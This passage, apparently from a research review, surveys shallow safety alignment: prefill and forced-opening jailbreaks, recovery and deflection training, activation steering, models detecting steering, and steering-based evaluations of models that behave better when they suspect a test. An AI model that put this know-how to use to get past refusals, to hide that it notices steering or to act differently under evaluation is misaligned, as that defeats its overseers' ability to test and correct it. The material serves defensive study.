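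The original models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests. When their replies had to open with a stock refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making such openings likely, and little in the process discourages this shortcut. People rarely write example replies that start harmfully and then refuse. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize.

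Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request agreeably 80% of the time, and 90% of those replies go on to give the harmful answer. Safety training then cuts the 80% to 0.1% but doesn't change the 90%. The model now gives a harmful answer in only 0.09% of replies, but anyone who can supply the opening still gets one 90% of the time. Prefill, which Anthropic has removed from its newer models, lets a user write the opening.

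*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the training stays shallow. When a model learns from an example, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", even a model without safety training is fairly sure what comes next, so the push is smaller. The paper proves that training barely changes the later tokens if the model is almost certain of each one. But the measured probabilities were only around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency, not the exact behavior.

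### Learning to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 256 recovery examples. Each one has a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, and the model learns to produce only the refusal. They left out the harmful beginning half the time, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. The training also included ordinary requests, for which the model had to keep its usual answers.

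The success rate of attacks that began the model's reply with 5 to 40 harmful tokens fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rate of an automated attack that optimizes the wording of the prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The same finding suggests a safeguard for providers that let customers fine-tune a model. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 88.9% without the penalty, but only to 4.6% with it. People who fine-tune downloaded weights can leave the penalty out.

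Later tests showed that recovery training works less well against long harmful openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. After a 500-token opening, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The ordinary version almost never refused, but the recovery-trained model had refused much more often when the openings were short.

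Lyu and colleagues found that recovery also depends on where the harmful text appears. They placed 25 to 100 tokens of it either at the start of a reply or partway through a refusal, and then let Llama 2 7B continue. They also trained a version of their own. For each training example, their program tried 32 positions along a refusal, found the one where harmful text was most likely to take over, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. The attack success rates were:

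| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Each method works best against the problem used in its training. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

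Zhang and colleagues' own defense works at any depth in a reply, but it is another detector outside the weights and runs during decoding. Chat models process special markers just before each reply, and safety training has taught them to evaluate the request at that point. The defense inserts these markers again at intervals while the model writes, and a probe reads the activations there. It stopped nearly all harmful replies at every length up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms, so the model evidently still represents the harm long after it has stopped refusing.

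Training a model to reason about requests may build some of that judgment into its weights. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. The trained models diverge strongly from the originals throughout replies to harmful requests, but only slightly on ordinary ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it decides whether to answer. The model's divergence from a version without the safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Divergence measures only how much training changed the predictions, so neither pattern proves that the model is hard to steer.

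### Answering beside the point

An attacker who controls the decoder can keep steering after the opening of a response. Suppose recovery training gives a model a 5% chance of turning back to a refusal at each token. The model would continue harmful text for 100 tokens only 0.6% of the time. If the attacker applied the reversed guide from the earlier refusal example at every token, the chance of turning back would fall to 0.7% per token, and the model would continue for 100 tokens 49% of the time.

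In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond safely without refusing. When asked how to steal from a museum, the model might explain how museums protect their collections. Such an answer is much harder to suppress than a refusal, because an attacker would have to block every harmless sentence about museums rather than a list of refusal words.

To build the training data, they had GPT-4o turn 100 harmful requests into harmless questions on the same subjects. They combined each request with 34 agreeable openings, which gave 3,400 examples. Each example has two replies with the same opening, a preferred one that answers the harmless question and a rejected one that answers the harmful request. Training minimizes:

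loss = −log σ(β × [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)]) − λ × log p(preferred)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and λ are adjustable weights. The first term widens the gap between the replies, and the second keeps the preferred one likely. The replies have identical openings, which cancel out of the first term, so the model can widen the gap only by changing its predictions for what follows.

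They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests with an attack that forces an agreeable start and suppresses refusals. They tried recovery training only on Llama 2:

| Model | Original | Recovery training | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

Scores on four short benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics fell by no more than about two points, and some rose. Llama 3.2 explicitly refused 86% of plain harmful requests, down from 96%, although none of its replies to them was harmful. A less visible drawback is that deflecting is less honest than refusing, because users can mistake a deflection for an answer. Someone with a legitimate question that sounds dangerous could get a reply to a different question without noticing, and the benchmarks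 contain few such questions.

The protection may also be narrower than it appears in the table. The attack's opening closely resembled the openings used in training, and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time against Llama 3.2 when the model was trained on the same data with a different formula. Deflection works because the attacker's signal suppresses refusals but doesn't identify correct harmful answers. A guide that does identify them could still steer the model away from its deflections.

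### When a model corrects itself

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a large model sometimes recovers from activation steering without being trained to, even though the steering continues at every token. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. They found the steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each vector, they chose a strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

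When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered toward body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The model openly restarted in 7.4% of steered replies, and the new attempt was better about half the time, so it successfully corrected itself in 3.8% of steered replies. The four smaller models successfully corrected themselves in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. Llama 3.3's rate of successful correction rose to 14.8% when a prompt told it to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting.

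Much of this self-correction comes from the model reading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of these replies to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The model can therefore detect a problem from the text alone, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

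The second control tested why a reply stays on topic after a correction. With steering still active, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 on average with no earlier text, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered reply, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text explains 21.8 of the 45.8-point gain, or just under half. The rest could come from internal resistance, or the correction may be more useful context than other on-topic text.

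Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas switching off random features did not. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

These experiments steered models off topic, not toward harmful answers. A steered model that gives a fluent, relevant answer to a harmful request has no obvious mistake to correct, so the self-correction rates may not apply to attacks.

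### Noticing isn't resisting

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected steering 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Llama 3 8B detected steering only 43.3% of the time. Before training, no model detected it more than about 8% of the time.

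Detection depends on how large the push is compared with the normal variation in that direction. If activations usually vary by 2 along a direction, a push of 1 is hard to detect, while a push of 8 stands out. On Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The models also detected vectors similar to those in training, but almost never those from principal component analysis, which pointed in different directions.

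Yet the trained models were easier to steer. Steering five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions succeeded more often than before training in every case, with the success rate rising from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B. When both were steered with a compliance vector, the trained Qwen model answered harmful requests at a rate 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original at every strength.

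This doesn't show that awareness makes a model easier to steer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen's replies were incoherent and so couldn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained version stayed fluent. The fine-tuning also did general damage. Without steering, the trained Qwen answered 23% of the harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma's score on a mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Training a copy on an unrelated task would help separate the effect of awareness from the effects of fine-tuning in general. But there was no sign that the ability to report steering helps a model resist it, perhaps because nothing in the training rewarded resistance.

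Other researchers train against steering more directly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) proposes randomly removing the refusal direction during training so that the model can't rely on it alone. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that varied refusal openings in training can weaken attacks that remove that direction. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), subtracting the direction that the defense had learned did not undo the defense on one model at the strength tested, although the paper notes that a better vector might. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning also disrupts simple steering of refusal. An attacker with the weights can compute a new vector after any such training, so a defense has to withstand vectors made for the retrained model.

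### Resisting the developer too

The steered activation is h + α × v, whoever adds the vector. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish beneficial steering from hostile steering. If training makes a model resist a certain kind of steering, it will also resist that steering when its developer applies it. Defenses such as AlphaSteer and AdaSteer work by steering the model, so training it to resist steering in general would make them less effective.

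Training a model to resist only steering away from refusal would also block some defenses, because defenders need to steer in both directions. AdaSteer's compliance vector, for example, keeps the model from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used preference training, which teaches a model to favor good replies over bad ones, to make Gemma 2 9B safer. The model then refused 31.2% of harmless questions. Steering it away from refusal cut that to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in attack success.

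Researchers compared preference training with two kinds of fine-tuning on refusals, one with reasoning and one without, on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. No method spread refusal over many components while also preserving the model's other abilities and letting developers correct refusals with small edits. Spreading refusal out should make it harder for attackers to remove, but can also make it harder for developers to adjust. Steering a single component of one Gemma version had little effect, apparently because other components compensated.

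### When steering is part of the test

Developers also use steering to evaluate models. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, so an evaluator can look for the direction that represents being tested and steer away from it. Tim Hua and colleagues steered models this way in 2025 to make them act as if they were in ordinary use.

Such a test assumes that the model neither notices the steering nor resists it. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If steering removes all suspicion, the evaluation measures a misbehavior rate of 10%. If the model notices the steering 95% of the time and takes it as a sign of a test, the measured rate is only 0.5%. In that case, good behavior under steering is weak evidence that the model is safe.

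Bad behavior under steering can also mislead evaluators, because a vector can weaken refusals by accident. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the test with unrelated vectors of the same length. They can also ask the model whether it detects anything unusual, although it might conceal that it does.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that steering-based evaluations may not stay reliable for long, because a short fine-tuning run was enough to teach models to detect steering. Without that training, their models rarely reported steering, so current evaluations may still work. But training a model to detect or resist steering makes it harder to evaluate by steering. Developers could run those evaluations on a copy saved before the training, but the results might not apply to the final model.

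### Could a model recognize authorized steering?

The conflict would disappear if a model could accept steering from its developer and resist everyone else's. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built something close to this by giving a model a separate input for steering. An ordinary model has to infer from the text what kind of writing should follow:

p(token | text) = sum over kinds of p(token | text, kind) × p(kind | text)

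Suppose a slang word has a probability of 1% in an encyclopedia and 20% in an online forum. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the text being from an encyclopedia and 10% to it being from a forum, the word's probability is 2.9%. A user who adds a few chatty sentences might lower the encyclopedia's probability to 30%, which raises the word's probability to 14.3%. If a separate input specifies that the text is from an encyclopedia, the word's probability can stay at 1%.

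The 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 such settings, each for a group of related features. An encoder, a separate part of the network, reads the settings and passes the result to the part that writes text. Nothing flows back, so the text can't rewrite the settings directly. During pretraining, the settings described the passage the model was about to predict, which taught it to rely on them. In use, the model predicts its own settings unless someone overrides them.

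Castillo and colleagues steered models toward various concepts, then attacked them with prompts designed to remove those concepts from the replies. Mancelle kept 92% of its original concept score, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5 3B steered by an ordinary prompt. Pythia 2.8B, which they had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt, is a fairer comparison because it is similar in strength to Mancelle, and it kept 85%. The gap widened when the attacker could optimize the model's input with full access to its gradients, with Mancelle keeping 81% and two fine-tuned versions of Pythia keeping 33% to 42%. Mancelle scored slightly lower than Pythia on most general benchmarks, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeated training data.

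This protects a provider's steering from users who control only the text. It doesn't verify who is using the separate input, and anyone who runs the weights can change the settings. Attacks that wrote directly into the activations weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

A provider could require a digital signature before its software adds a vector. That check would be outside the model, so people with the weights could avoid it by running different software. Training the model to check for a secret signal in its activations would put the check inside the weights, but the result would still be activations that someone could set directly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did something similar when they studied how Gemma detects steering. They calculated what an added vector would have turned into by the final layer and inserted it there, skipping the layers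 in between. The model was as likely to report steering as when they steered it in the usual way.
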